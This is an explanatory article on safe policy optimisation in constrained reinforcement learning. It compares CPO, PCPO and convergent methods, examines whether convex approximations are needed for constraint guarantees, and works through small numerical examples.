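# Safe policy optimisation with first-order methods: are convex approximations needed for constraint guarantees?

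## What does safe policy optimisation ask for, and where is it non-convex?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, for outcomes that the designers want to keep rare. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes an industrial robot arm that could damage the plant or hurt people nearby while learning to assemble a new product. Such an agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a fixed limit. Safe policy optimisation pursues that goal by directly adjusting the agent's decision rule, which is now usually a neural network.

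Reward and cost are both non-convex functions of the network's weights, whereas the strongest results in optimisation theory apply to convex problems. Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) therefore solves a convex approximation at each update. Researchers have also claimed constraint guarantees for later methods that take gradient steps directly on the non-convex problem. Whether convex approximations are needed depends on where the non-convexity arises and which policies each guarantee covers.

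### The constrained problem

Researchers usually model the task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and cite Altman's 1999 book for the theory. A CMDP consists of states s, actions a, probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and one or more cost functions C, each with a limit d. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. The reward return and the cost return of a policy are then

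J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where the expectation runs over everything that can happen when the agent follows π. The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the distance d − J_C(π) is its slack.

The limit applies to an average, so if an accident has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.25, a policy that causes an accident in every fourth episode is feasible. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists other ways to write the constraint: a bound on the mean cost per step, a bound on the probability that the total cost exceeds the limit, or a condition on every single step. Most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost, so "safe" in this literature generally means that the expected cumulative cost is within the limit.

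Two more quantities describe what happens when the policy changes. The advantage A^π(s,a) measures how much more return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, compared with following π from the start; the cost has its own version, A_C^π. The discounted state distribution d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π) measures how often the agent is in each state. Together they give an exact formula for the effect of replacing π by a new policy π′:

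J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C^π(s,a) ],  with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′.

The same formula holds for reward. Its states come from the new policy, but the agent has data only from the old one. Most methods therefore replace d^π′ with d^π and call the result a surrogate.

The surrogate is accurate only while the two policies stay close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in state s equals Σₐ π′(a|s) log( π′(a|s) / π(a|s) ). It is zero when the policies agree in that state. The trust region of radius δ is the set of policies π′ whose KL divergence from the current policy π, averaged over states drawn from d^π, is at most δ.

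### What convexity gives an optimiser

A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. A function f is convex if its graph between any two points x and y never rises above the chord joining them: f(wx + (1−w)y) ≤ w f(x) + (1−w) f(y) for every weight w from 0 to 1. A function is concave if its negative is convex. A convex optimisation problem minimises a convex function, or maximises a concave one, over a feasible set defined by convex inequalities and linear equations.

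The main benefit of convexity is that any local optimum is also a global one, as Boyd and Vandenberghe point out in *Convex Optimization*. An optimiser can therefore stop when it finds no improvement nearby. Averaging two feasible solutions also gives a feasible solution.

The same problem can be convex in one form and non-convex in another. For example, Boyd and Vandenberghe minimise x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁/(1+x₂²) ≤ 0 and (x₁+x₂)² = 0. The first constraint function is not convex and the second is not linear, so this is not a convex problem by their definition. But the constraints are equivalent to x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the problem is convex when written that way. Similarly, the CMDP can be convex in one form and non-convex in another.

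### One problem, three descriptions

Suppose an agent starts in state 1. With probability p it takes a risky action and reaches state 2; otherwise the episode ends at no cost. In state 2 it takes a second risky action with probability q and incurs cost 1. An episode lasts at most two steps, so we ignore discounting. The cost return is pq, and we set its limit to 0.25.

The policies (p, q) = (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) both have a cost of exactly 0.25, so both are feasible. Their midpoint (0.625, 0.625) has a cost of about 0.39, so it is infeasible. The set of feasible policies, which is the region under the hyperbola pq = 0.25, is therefore non-convex in the action probabilities. The non-convexity comes from the product pq, which arises because how often the agent faces the second choice depends on how it made the first. Almost any task with more than one step has this structure.

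The reward objective has the same problem, because it is not concave in the policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves this with a small decision process whose value is also a product of two action probabilities, times a reward r. The value is 9r/16 when both probabilities are 3/4 and r/16 when both are 1/4, so the average is 5r/16. The midpoint policy, with both at 1/2, earns only 4r/16, whereas a concave function would be at least as high as the average there.

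If we toss a fair coin before each episode and follow (1, 0.25) on heads and (0.25, 1) on tails, the expected cost is 0.25, because each policy has an expected cost of 0.25. This way of averaging the two policies respects the limit, and it differs from averaging their probabilities.

The occupancy measure makes this averaging precise. It is the discounted frequency of each state-action pair, ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π). If C(s,a) stands for the expected cost of action a in state s, the cost return is Σ ρ(s,a) C(s,a) / (1−γ), which is linear in ρ, and so is the reward return. A table of numbers ρ ≥ 0 is a valid occupancy measure exactly when it satisfies the Bellman flow equations, a point that *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) includes in its background theory. In normalised form these equations are

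Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)  for every state s,

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′,a′). They express a balance: the agent is in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Since the equations are linear as well, the whole CMDP becomes a linear program, the simplest kind of convex problem.

The linear program's solution is a table of frequencies ρ(s,a), which has to be converted into a policy for the agent. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does this with π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a′), where the sum is over all actions a′ in s. In states the agent never visits, the policy can be anything. Applied to the coin toss, the formula gives an ordinary policy that doesn't need the coin. The agent reaches state 2 in 62.5% of episodes and takes the second risk in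 25% of all episodes, so q = 0.25/0.625 = 0.4.

| Policy | p | q | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the probabilities | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.39 |
| Midpoint of the occupancy measures (coin toss) | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The value 0.4 is lower than 0.625 because four in five arrivals in state 2 come from the first policy, which is the cautious one there.

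*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality, and the key step uses the convexity of the set of occupancy measures for continuous states and actions too. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that this set becomes non-convex if policies must be deterministic rather than randomised. In the example, a deterministic agent's cost is either 0 or 1. The restriction matters because a CMDP, unlike an ordinary decision process, may have no deterministic optimal policy (*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, 2021).

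The linear program has one unknown for every state-action pair and requires the transition probabilities. Achiam and colleagues accept linear programming for finite CMDPs with known models, but a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many state-action pairs, and its model is usually unknown. So practitioners search over the weights θ of a network that outputs the action probabilities, which gives the third description of the problem.

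Non-convexity returns there, and from a new source. A network commonly turns its raw outputs (the logits) into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Mei, Xiao and colleagues show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) that expected reward can be non-concave in the logits even in a problem with a single state, where it is linear in the probabilities. With several states, the two sources combine. For example, the two-state agent could have one logit difference per state. The policies (0.9, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.9) each have cost 0.225, but halfway between them in logits, both probabilities are about 0.63 and the cost is about 0.40. Hidden layers and weights shared between states complicate the problem further in a real network.

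Representing the policy with a neural network loses the problem's convex description more than it loses good policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, measured by the summed differences in action probabilities, it can also match the policy's occupancy measure to within ε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, which still shrinks with ε. However, a straight line in weight space between two good policies may leave the feasible set.

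### Step length, gradients and curvature

Convexity is one property that an optimiser can use. Smoothness is another, and neither implies the other. A function f is L-smooth if, for all θ and θ′,

| f(θ′) − f(θ) − ∇f(θ)·(θ′−θ) | ≤ (L/2) ‖θ′−θ‖².

If we predict the new value of f by following the tangent at the current point, the error is at most L/2 times the squared step length, so halving the step reduces the worst-case error by a factor of four.

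The cost pq has L = 1 in the probabilities. Suppose the agent is at (0.5, 0.4), where the cost is 0.20 and the limit is 0.25, and it raises both probabilities by 0.055. The tangent predicts a cost of 0.2495, which is within the limit, but the true cost is 0.2525. The smoothness inequality bounds the prediction error on this step by about 0.003, so an optimiser that added this bound to its prediction would have rejected the step. Convexity would not have helped with this check. The tangent of a convex function never lies above the function, so a linear prediction often underestimates a convex cost and can accept a step that breaks the limit.

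However, L can be very large. Mei and colleagues obtain L = 5/2 for the one-state softmax problem with rewards between 0 and 1. For longer tasks, Agarwal and colleagues use 2γ|A|/(1−γ)³ for a policy written as a table of probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.99, this is about four million, so the usual safe step size, 1/L, is tiny. This value is a worst-case bound, and the constant may be much smaller for a particular task.

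An optimiser can be first-order or second-order whether or not the problem is convex. A first-order method, such as stochastic gradient descent or Adam, uses only gradients. A second-order method also uses a curvature matrix, with one row and one column for each weight, to rescale the gradient. In safe policy optimisation, this is usually the Fisher matrix, which is the curvature of the KL divergence at the current policy. It doesn't include the curvature of the reward or the cost, which is presumably why Agarwal and colleagues call the natural policy gradient, the standard method that uses this matrix, "quasi second-order". Rescaling can give a better bound on the number of iterations. For a policy stored as a table, with exact gradients and no cost constraint, they show that the natural policy gradient needs at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations to reach an error of ε, regardless of the number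 of states. Their bound for plain projected gradient ascent grows with the number of states.

Whether a problem is convex doesn't dictate how a method computes its steps. Gradient descent works well on convex problems, and a Fisher matrix can rescale steps on a non-convex one. People easily confuse the two distinctions because CPO pairs a convex approximation with the Fisher matrix, while competing methods pair the non-convex loss with Adam.

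Non-convexity does not always stop a gradient method from finding the best policy. Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients converges to the global optimum at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Their proof needs both smoothness and a gradient-dominance inequality, which ensures that the gradient does not vanish before the policy is optimal. The result covers tabular policies that maximise reward without a cost limit, so it does not settle the constrained case.

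### What a guarantee may cover

When a paper on safe policy optimisation claims a constraint guarantee, the claim can concern quite different sets of policies.

A per-iterate guarantee covers every policy that training produces. The robot arm needs this if it learns on the factory floor, and Achiam and colleagues claim a version of it, "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes it as much harder to obtain than safety of the final policy, and as typically dependent on extra assumptions such as a safe starting policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every policy its algorithm executes is safe, provided that its confidence bounds on costs and transitions hold. It then proves that the average of those policies' occupancy measures is also safe, because the set of safe occupancy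 measures is convex.

The reverse inference fails, because individual policies can break the limit even when the average cost over training meets it. Many theorems bound only that average. In the two-state example, an agent that alternates between (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5) has costs of 0.45 and 0.05. The average is exactly 0.25, but the first policy breaks the limit, and training may end on it. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) stress this problem for primal-dual methods, which alternate between updating the policy and updating a weight on the constraint, and can oscillate as a result. Because an engineer deploys one policy, they prove that the last policy converges. For tabular problems, they reduce the number of episodes such a guarantee requires for accuracy ε from order ε⁻¹⁴ to order ε⁻⁶, up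 to logarithmic factors. A last-iterate theorem still permits violations during training, so it would suit a robot that trains in simulation before deployment, but not one that learns beside people.

For general non-convex problems, theorists often settle for a stationary point, where no small feasible change improves the objective to first order. When there are constraints, this is called a KKT point. An exact KKT point satisfies the constraint but need not be a good policy, and an approximate one can be very bad. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of states with the only reward at the far end and a policy that moves towards it too rarely. With H = 600 states along the way, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹ even though the policy's return is at least 75 units below the optimum, so no practical test of the gradient could distinguish this policy from one that has converged. These theorems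 also often guarantee only that some policy among the T produced in training is nearly stationary. Without convexity, the average of the T policies may be worse than all of them, so the agent has to evaluate the candidates and choose one.

All of these claims also depend on which update the theorem describes. Achiam and colleagues prove their bounds for an idealised update and say that CPO computes an approximation to it. A theorem about the idealised update applies to the implemented one only as far as someone has bounded the difference between them.

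## Why do many methods solve a convex approximation instead?

CPO starts from an update that an agent cannot compute directly. From the current policy π_k, the agent should move to the policy that solves

maximise J(π)  subject to  J_C(π) ≤ d  and  D(π, π_k) ≤ δ,

where the last condition is the trust region. Because all the agent's data come from π_k, Achiam and colleagues replace both returns with surrogates, and then simplify the surrogates as functions of the network's weights θ. Both replacements introduce errors, but only the simplification in θ makes the problem convex in the weights.

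### Replacing the returns with surrogates

Written out in full, the cost surrogate is

Ĵ_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s,a) ],  with s drawn from the states of π_k and a from π.

Here A_C is the cost advantage under π_k, and the reward surrogate Ĵ(π) has the same form. The update now maximises Ĵ(π) subject to Ĵ_C(π) ≤ d and the same trust region. At π_k, each surrogate has the same value and gradient as the return it replaces. Researchers therefore often call the surrogates first-order approximations, although they need not be linear, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

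The surrogates are linear in the action probabilities, though not in θ. Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues (2026) show this for the reward surrogate in *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* and add that the trust region is convex in the probabilities. The same argument applies to the cost surrogate, so if the policy is a table of probabilities, CPO's surrogate problem is already convex.

The two-state agent's true cost is pq. At the current policy, (p, q) = (0.5, 0.4), the surrogate cost of a new policy (p′, q′) is 0.20 + 0.4(p′ − 0.5) + 0.5(q′ − 0.4), the tangent plane to pq at that point. The surrogate has no p′q′ term because it is calculated as if the agent will still reach state 2 in half of all episodes.

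That assumption can slow learning down. Deshmukh and colleagues built a small task in which the best first action brings an immediate loss and a large later payoff. Under a random policy, this action has an advantage of −7, because the agent hasn't yet learned to collect the payoff. Three standard methods that treat one decision at a time first moved away from the action. They still ended close to the optimum, but needed an average of 2.1 to 3.3 updates to reach 90% of it, compared with 1.4 for the method Deshmukh and colleagues propose.

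Their method keeps the products. It represents the new policy by the logarithms of its probability ratios to the old one, which turns the objective into a difference of two convex functions. The algorithm replaces one of them with its tangent, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. The convergence proofs cover only tabular policies with exact solutions, and the authors say the guarantees don't apply to the version they ran. Their problem also has no cost limit, so the work is relevant to convexifying an update but not to satisfying constraints.

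### Linearising in the weights

For a neural network, Achiam and colleagues make the surrogate problem convex in θ by expanding it around the current weights θ_k. Let x = θ − θ_k be the step, g the gradient of the reward surrogate, b the gradient of the cost surrogate, and H the Fisher matrix. Let c = J_C(π_k) − d, so that c is negative when the policy has slack. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at θ_k, so its expansion begins with the quadratic term. The approximate problem is

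maximise gᵀx  subject to  c + bᵀx ≤ 0  and  ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The cost constraint allows everything on one side of a plane, and the trust region is an ellipsoid. Both sets are convex and the objective is linear.

The argument for the expansion is that steps are short. Step length scales with √δ, so the error of a linear approximation scales with δ. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, concede that the real constraint set may be non-convex, but argue that linearisation is accurate enough when δ is small. They set δ to 0.0001 in their experiments, whereas Achiam and colleagues used 0.01.

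*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), which introduces the rival method CUP, disputes this. It argues that the expansions used by CPO and by Yang and colleagues inevitably produce a "significant deviation" from the original problem, especially in large systems. As partial support, it cites two robot tasks on which the initial policies of both methods could break the limit. This is weak evidence about linearisation, because random starting weights, errors in the surrogate and sampling noise could also cause early violations.

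### Solving for the step

A network has thousands of weights, but the approximate problem has only a few constraints. Duality makes use of this. Put a multiplier κ on the trust region (Achiam and colleagues write λ) and a multiplier νᵢ on each of the m cost constraints. For fixed multipliers, the best step is

x = (1/κ) H⁻¹v,  where v = g − Σ νᵢbᵢ.

If we substitute this step back into the problem, only the multipliers remain unknown:

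minimise  vᵀH⁻¹v / (2κ) + κδ − Σ νᵢcᵢ  over κ > 0 and νᵢ ≥ 0.

This dual problem is convex and has m + 1 unknowns. (Achiam and colleagues write its second term as κδ/2, which corresponds to writing the trust region as xᵀHx ≤ δ.) If some step satisfies all the constraints strictly, strong duality holds, and the best multipliers give the exact global solution of the approximate problem.

With one cost constraint there is a formula. Let G = gᵀH⁻¹g, M = gᵀH⁻¹b and B = bᵀH⁻¹b. The algorithm can first try ν = 0, which gives the step √(2δ/G) H⁻¹g. This is the step of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the method without cost limits on which CPO builds. If that step satisfies the linearised cost constraint, it is the answer. Otherwise, provided a feasible step exists,

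κ = √( (G − M²/B) / (2δ − c²/B) )  and  ν = (M + κc) / B.

The remaining difficulty is computing H⁻¹. Achiam and colleagues controlled a simulated four-legged robot with a network that had 32 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 8 outputs. It has about 4,500 weights, so H has about 20 million entries, and much larger networks are common. CPO avoids inverting H by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximately solves Hy = g for y by multiplying H with a series of trial vectors. It solves Hy = b the same way. *KFCPO* (2025) instead approximates H by a structured product of smaller matrices.

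Because of these approximations, the computed step may still violate the surrogate constraints, so CPO runs a backtracking line search. It tests the full step against sample estimates of the surrogate cost and the KL divergence. If the step fails, CPO multiplies it by a fixed factor below 1 and tests again.

Suppose the two-state agent earns a reward of 1 for each risky action, so that J = p + pq. Its policy is again (0.5, 0.4), with one logit for each state. The cost limit is 0.25 and δ = 0.01. Then g = (0.35, 0.12), b = (0.10, 0.12) and c = −0.05, and H is diagonal with entries 1/6 and 0.08. The formula gives ν ≈ 0.50, so CPO subtracts about half a unit of reward for each unit of predicted cost.

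| Policy | p | q | Linearised cost | Surrogate cost | True cost | Reward return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.700 |
| After a reward-only step (ν = 0) | 0.577 | 0.454 | 0.2577 | 0.2579 | 0.2621 | 0.839 |
| After CPO's step | 0.582 | 0.434 | 0.2500 | 0.2499 | 0.2527 | 0.835 |

CPO's full step passes the line search because its surrogate cost is below the limit of 0.25 and its KL divergence is about 0.0099, but its true cost is 0.2527. The line search tests the surrogate, so it can detect errors from linearising in θ but not errors in the surrogate itself. Achiam and colleagues bound how far the true cost can exceed the limit under their idealised update.

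The example also shows why it matters when the multiplier is computed. A primal-dual method carries ν over from one update to the next and raises it only when the measured cost is above the limit. Here the measured cost is 0.20, so a multiplier that starts at zero stays at zero, and the agent takes the reward-only step to a cost of 0.262. CPO recomputes ν at each update using the cost it predicts for the next policy, so it reacts before the cost reaches the limit. This enforces only the linearised constraints exactly, although Achiam and colleagues claim exact enforcement without that qualification.

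### When no feasible step exists

A policy may already be over the limit, either because of a bad step or because training started there. Within the trust region, the linearised cost can fall by at most √(2δB). If the excess c is larger than this, the plane does not intersect the ellipsoid and no step satisfies both constraints. In the example, √(2δB) is about 0.069. If the limit were 0.15 instead of 0.25, the policy would be 0.05 over it, and the ordinary CPO problem would still have a solution. If the limit were 0.12, the policy would be 0.08 over it, and the problem would have no solution.

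This test is an advantage of the convex form. If an optimiser runs gradient steps on a non-convex problem and finds no feasible point, it is unclear whether none exists or the optimiser got stuck. CPO's test determines from two numbers, c and B, whether the approximate problem has a feasible point. However, curvature that the linear constraint leaves out may make the true problem easier or harder.

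When the test fails, CPO ignores reward and takes the recovery step

x = −√(2δ/B) H⁻¹b,

which reduces the linearised cost as much as the trust region allows. A line search follows here too. The choice of direction is principled: as the overlap between the plane's feasible side and the ellipsoid shrinks to a point, the ordinary solution approaches this same step. Achiam and colleagues give the rule for a single constraint, which is all their experiments needed.

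Researchers still use this template. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains a quantile of the cost instead of its mean, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an intrinsic term to the cost. The CPO-based versions of both keep the linear objective and constraint, the quadratic trust region, and a step that reduces cost when the constraint is violated. *SB-TRPO* (2025) blends a reward direction with a cost direction, and describes the surrogates and the quadratic expansion as standard approximations "required for tractability".

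### Taking the reward step first

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), the method of Yang and colleagues, splits the update in two. It first takes the TRPO step y = √(2δ/G) H⁻¹g, as if there were no cost limit. It then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised cost constraint:

x = y − max( 0, (bᵀy + c) / (bᵀW⁻¹b) ) · W⁻¹b.

The matrix W defines the distance used to find the nearest point. This distance approximates the KL divergence when W = H and is the ordinary distance between weight vectors when W is the identity matrix.

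A plane always has a nearest point, provided b isn't zero, so PCPO always has a feasible problem and needs no separate recovery rule. Yang and colleagues present this as an advantage over CPO, whose recovery steps may make slow progress. CPO's problem stays feasible for small violations, as in the example with a limit of 0.15, so they overstate the difference by writing that it becomes infeasible when the current policy violates the constraint.

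PCPO avoids infeasibility by letting the projection leave the trust region. For a policy over the limit, Yang and colleagues bound the KL divergence of the update by δ + c²/(2B) instead of δ. With the limit at 0.12, any step that reaches the plane has an approximate KL divergence of at least 0.0133, although δ is 0.01. CPO would stay within δ and spread the correction over several updates. Which is safer depends on how accurate the linear model is outside the trust region.

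Splitting the update can also reduce reward, because PCPO takes its first step without regard to the constraint. With the original limit of 0.25 and the KL projection, the two-state agent moves to about (0.572, 0.442), where its reward return is 0.825, compared with 0.835 for CPO. Its surrogate cost is 0.2501, just over the limit. CPO's line search would have shortened this step, but PCPO has none. *CSPO* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which PCPO's update is simpler but enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

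The choice of distance changes where the method can stop. Yang and colleagues show that when training stops on the constraint boundary, the KL version stops where g points in the same direction as b, which is the KKT condition. The version with ordinary distance stops where H⁻¹g points in the direction of b. This condition is different unless b is an eigenvector of H, so that version can stop at a policy that a small feasible change would improve. The analysis assumes a smooth objective and a closed, convex constraint set. The set defined by a linearised constraint is convex, but the true set of feasible weights generally isn't.

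### A sequence of convex problems that converges

CPO and PCPO convexify each update in order to compute it. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use convex problems to prove where training ends. At each iteration, their algorithm runs the current policy and obtains a sampled cost Ĉ_k and a sampled gradient b̂_k. It then builds a quadratic model of the cost,

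D_k(θ) = Ĉ_k + b̂_k·(θ − θ_k) + τ‖θ − θ_k‖²,

with a fixed τ > 0, and builds a model of the negative reward in the same way. One sampled trajectory is a noisy guide, so the algorithm averages each new model with the earlier ones:

D̄_k(θ) = (1 − ρ_k) D̄_{k−1}(θ) + ρ_k D_k(θ).

The algorithm minimises the averaged reward model while keeping the averaged cost model within the limit. This is a convex problem with a unique solution θ̄_k. If no θ satisfies the constraint, the algorithm instead finds the θ̄_k that needs the smallest relaxation of the limit. In either case, it moves only part of the way towards θ̄_k: θ_{k+1} = (1 − η_k)θ_k + η_k θ̄_k.

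Unlike the trust region in CPO, the quadratic term is part of the cost constraint itself and involves no Fisher matrix. If the sampled values were exact and τ were at least half the smoothness constant L, the model D_k would never underestimate the true cost. Some safe methods rely on this property, but Yu and colleagues allow any positive τ, so their models may underestimate the true cost.

According to the theorem, if some subsequence of the weights converges, its limit is almost surely a stationary point of the original non-convex problem. The proof uses the convexity of the limiting model. The limit of the weights is this model's global optimum, so it satisfies the model's KKT conditions. Since the model and the original problem agree in value and gradient at that point, the limit also satisfies the original problem's KKT conditions.

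Several assumptions support this argument:

- The weights lie in a compact set, and rewards and costs are bounded.
- The sampled returns are continuously differentiable in θ, and they and their derivatives are uniformly Lipschitz, which means that a single constant limits how fast they change. A network with ReLU units, whose outputs have kinks, doesn't strictly meet this condition.
- The weights ρ_k and η_k shrink, but slowly enough that each has an infinite sum, while their squares have finite sums. The ratio η_k/ρ_k must go to zero, so that the models average out the noise faster than the policy moves. Powers such as η_k = k^(−3/4) and ρ_k = k^(−2/3) satisfy this. The initial step must also be small enough.
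- Some θ satisfies the limiting cost constraint strictly (Slater's condition).
- Training starts from a feasible policy. Otherwise, every stationary point of the problem of minimising the violation must itself be feasible, or the algorithm could settle on an unsafe policy.

The last assumption is hard to verify for a neural network. Yu and colleagues suggest trying several starting points, because the assumption is not needed once one iterate is feasible.

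The method was tested on a linear control problem with 15 state variables and 8 controls, where the policy is a matrix rather than a neural network. Over 50 repetitions, it took about 600 policy updates on average to come within 0.02% of the best objective value, against about 5,500 for a primal-dual method. The number of updates varied widely between repetitions. Each update also requires solving a convex problem, so the comparison does not measure computing time.

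The theorem does not cover the policies produced before convergence. The proof shows that constraint violations vanish in the long run with probability one, but it does not bound their size or frequency before then. In the experiment, training started from a policy that violated the constraint and took about 100 iterations to become feasible. Yu and colleagues state that their algorithm does not guarantee safe exploration during training.

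## Does the constraint guarantee come from the convex approximation?

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Achiam and colleagues bound the cost of each policy during training, provided that the agent solves CPO's surrogate problem exactly. The bound comes from the trust region, which keeps consecutive policies close together. Their proof uses this closeness but not convexity in the weights.

### How the bound works

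The exact formula for a change in cost averages the cost advantage over the states that the new policy π′ visits. Let Ā(s) be the expected cost advantage of π′ in state s, which is the average of A_C^π(s,a) over the actions that π′ chooses there. The formula then splits into two sums:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) · [ Σ d^π(s) Ā(s) + Σ ( d^π′(s) − d^π(s) ) Ā(s) ].

The sum that contains only d^π is the change the surrogate predicts. The rest is the surrogate's error from using the old policy's states. Achiam and colleagues bound this error in three steps.

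1. Let ε_C be the largest value of |Ā(s)| in any state. The error sum is then at most ε_C · Σ |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)|.
2. The total variation distance D_TV in a state is half the summed differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues prove that Σ |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average of D_TV over the old policy's states. The factor 1/(1−γ) allows for the possibility that one changed action alters every later state.
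3. By Pinsker's inequality, D_TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Within a trust region of radius δ, the average of D_TV is therefore at most √(δ/2).

If the surrogate cost of π′ is within the limit, multiplying these factors gives

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1−γ)².

The two-state example has the same structure. When the policy changes from (p, q) to (p′, q′), the surrogate omits exactly the term (p′ − p)(q′ − q). The factor p′ − p is the change in how often the agent reaches state 2, and q′ − q is the new policy's expected cost advantage there. If the policy changes in only one state, the surrogate is exact.

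This argument does not use the weights θ. Achiam and colleagues state the result for any set of policies that contains the current one, so it would hold even if the agent were choosing from a list of ten unrelated policies, with no gradients. The policy π′ also does not have to be the best one available, because the same cost bound applies to any policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint and lies in the trust region. An optimiser that gets stuck in a poor local optimum within these limits loses reward, but the cost bound still holds.

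The bound on lost reward also requires the new policy to do at least as well as the current one on the reward surrogate. An exact solution ensures this if the current policy is feasible, because keeping the current policy is then an allowed solution. This argument fails when the current policy violates a constraint.

Convexity helps CPO find a policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint, but the bound does not depend on the method used to find that policy.

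Violations also do not add up from one update to the next, because the bound is measured from d, not from the previous policy's cost. The bound holds only while the agent can satisfy the surrogate constraint, so it does not cover CPO's recovery steps.

### How large a violation the bound permits

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the excess is

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² · ε_C ≈ 1,400 ε_C.

Suppose each step costs 0 or 1 and the limit is 25. The discounted cost of any policy is then at most 1/(1−γ) = 100. Suppose also that in some state the new policy is ten percentage points more likely to take an action that leads to one extra unit of cost. Then ε_C is at least 0.1, and the theorem's upper bound on the cost is at least 25 + 140 = 165, which rules out nothing because no policy can cost more than 100. The bound falls below 100 only when ε_C is below about 0.054, and it rules out a doubling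 of the cost to 50 only when ε_C is below about 0.018.

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the multiple from 1,400 to about 5,600. Their cost limits were between 0.1 and 10. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* extends the analysis to a different constraint, but its bound also loosens in proportion to 1/(1−γ)² unless the trust region shrinks to compensate.

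Shrinking the trust region reduces the possible excess slowly. The bound depends on √δ, so if ε_C stayed at 0.1, reducing the excess from 140 to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. In practice ε_C usually falls too, because a policy that barely changes has a small expected advantage relative to its predecessor. If ε_C fell in proportion to √δ, a δ 140 times smaller would be enough. But the trust region limits only the average KL divergence, so the policy can still change a lot in a state the agent rarely visits. That state counts towards ε_C, and the agent has few samples from which to estimate the expected advantage there.

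These numbers describe the worst case. In experiments, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept the constrained cost almost exactly at the limit in their two simplest environments, so typical errors there were far smaller than the theorem's bound. But the theorem doesn't guarantee such close control, because with ordinary settings a very unsafe policy would also satisfy its bound.

### An update that would guarantee the limit

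Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that would remove the excess. Instead of calculating the possible error afterwards, the agent includes it in the constraint:

J_C(π_k) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s,a) ] + β √D(π, π_k) ≤ d.

Here D is the average KL divergence, and β must be at least √2 · γ · ε_C / (1−γ)². The left side is then an upper bound on the true cost of π, so every policy that satisfies the constraint is feasible. A similar penalty in the objective ensures that reward never falls. If training starts from a feasible policy, the problem always has a solution because the agent can stay at π_k, where the penalty is zero.

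This would guarantee that every iterate satisfies the constraint, without requiring the problem to be convex in θ. But the steps are tiny. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, β is about 1,400. If the slack is 5 and an update leaves the surrogate cost unchanged, its KL divergence can be at most (5/1,400)², or about 0.000013. This is nearly 800 times smaller than CPO's δ of 0.01, so the step is about 28 times shorter.

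An agent with no slack in the constraint may be unable to update its policy at all. For small steps, the penalty and the largest possible reduction in surrogate cost both grow in proportion to step length. If β is large, the penalty grows faster, so every step away from π_k breaks the constraint. The penalty in the objective may likewise outweigh any gain in surrogate reward.

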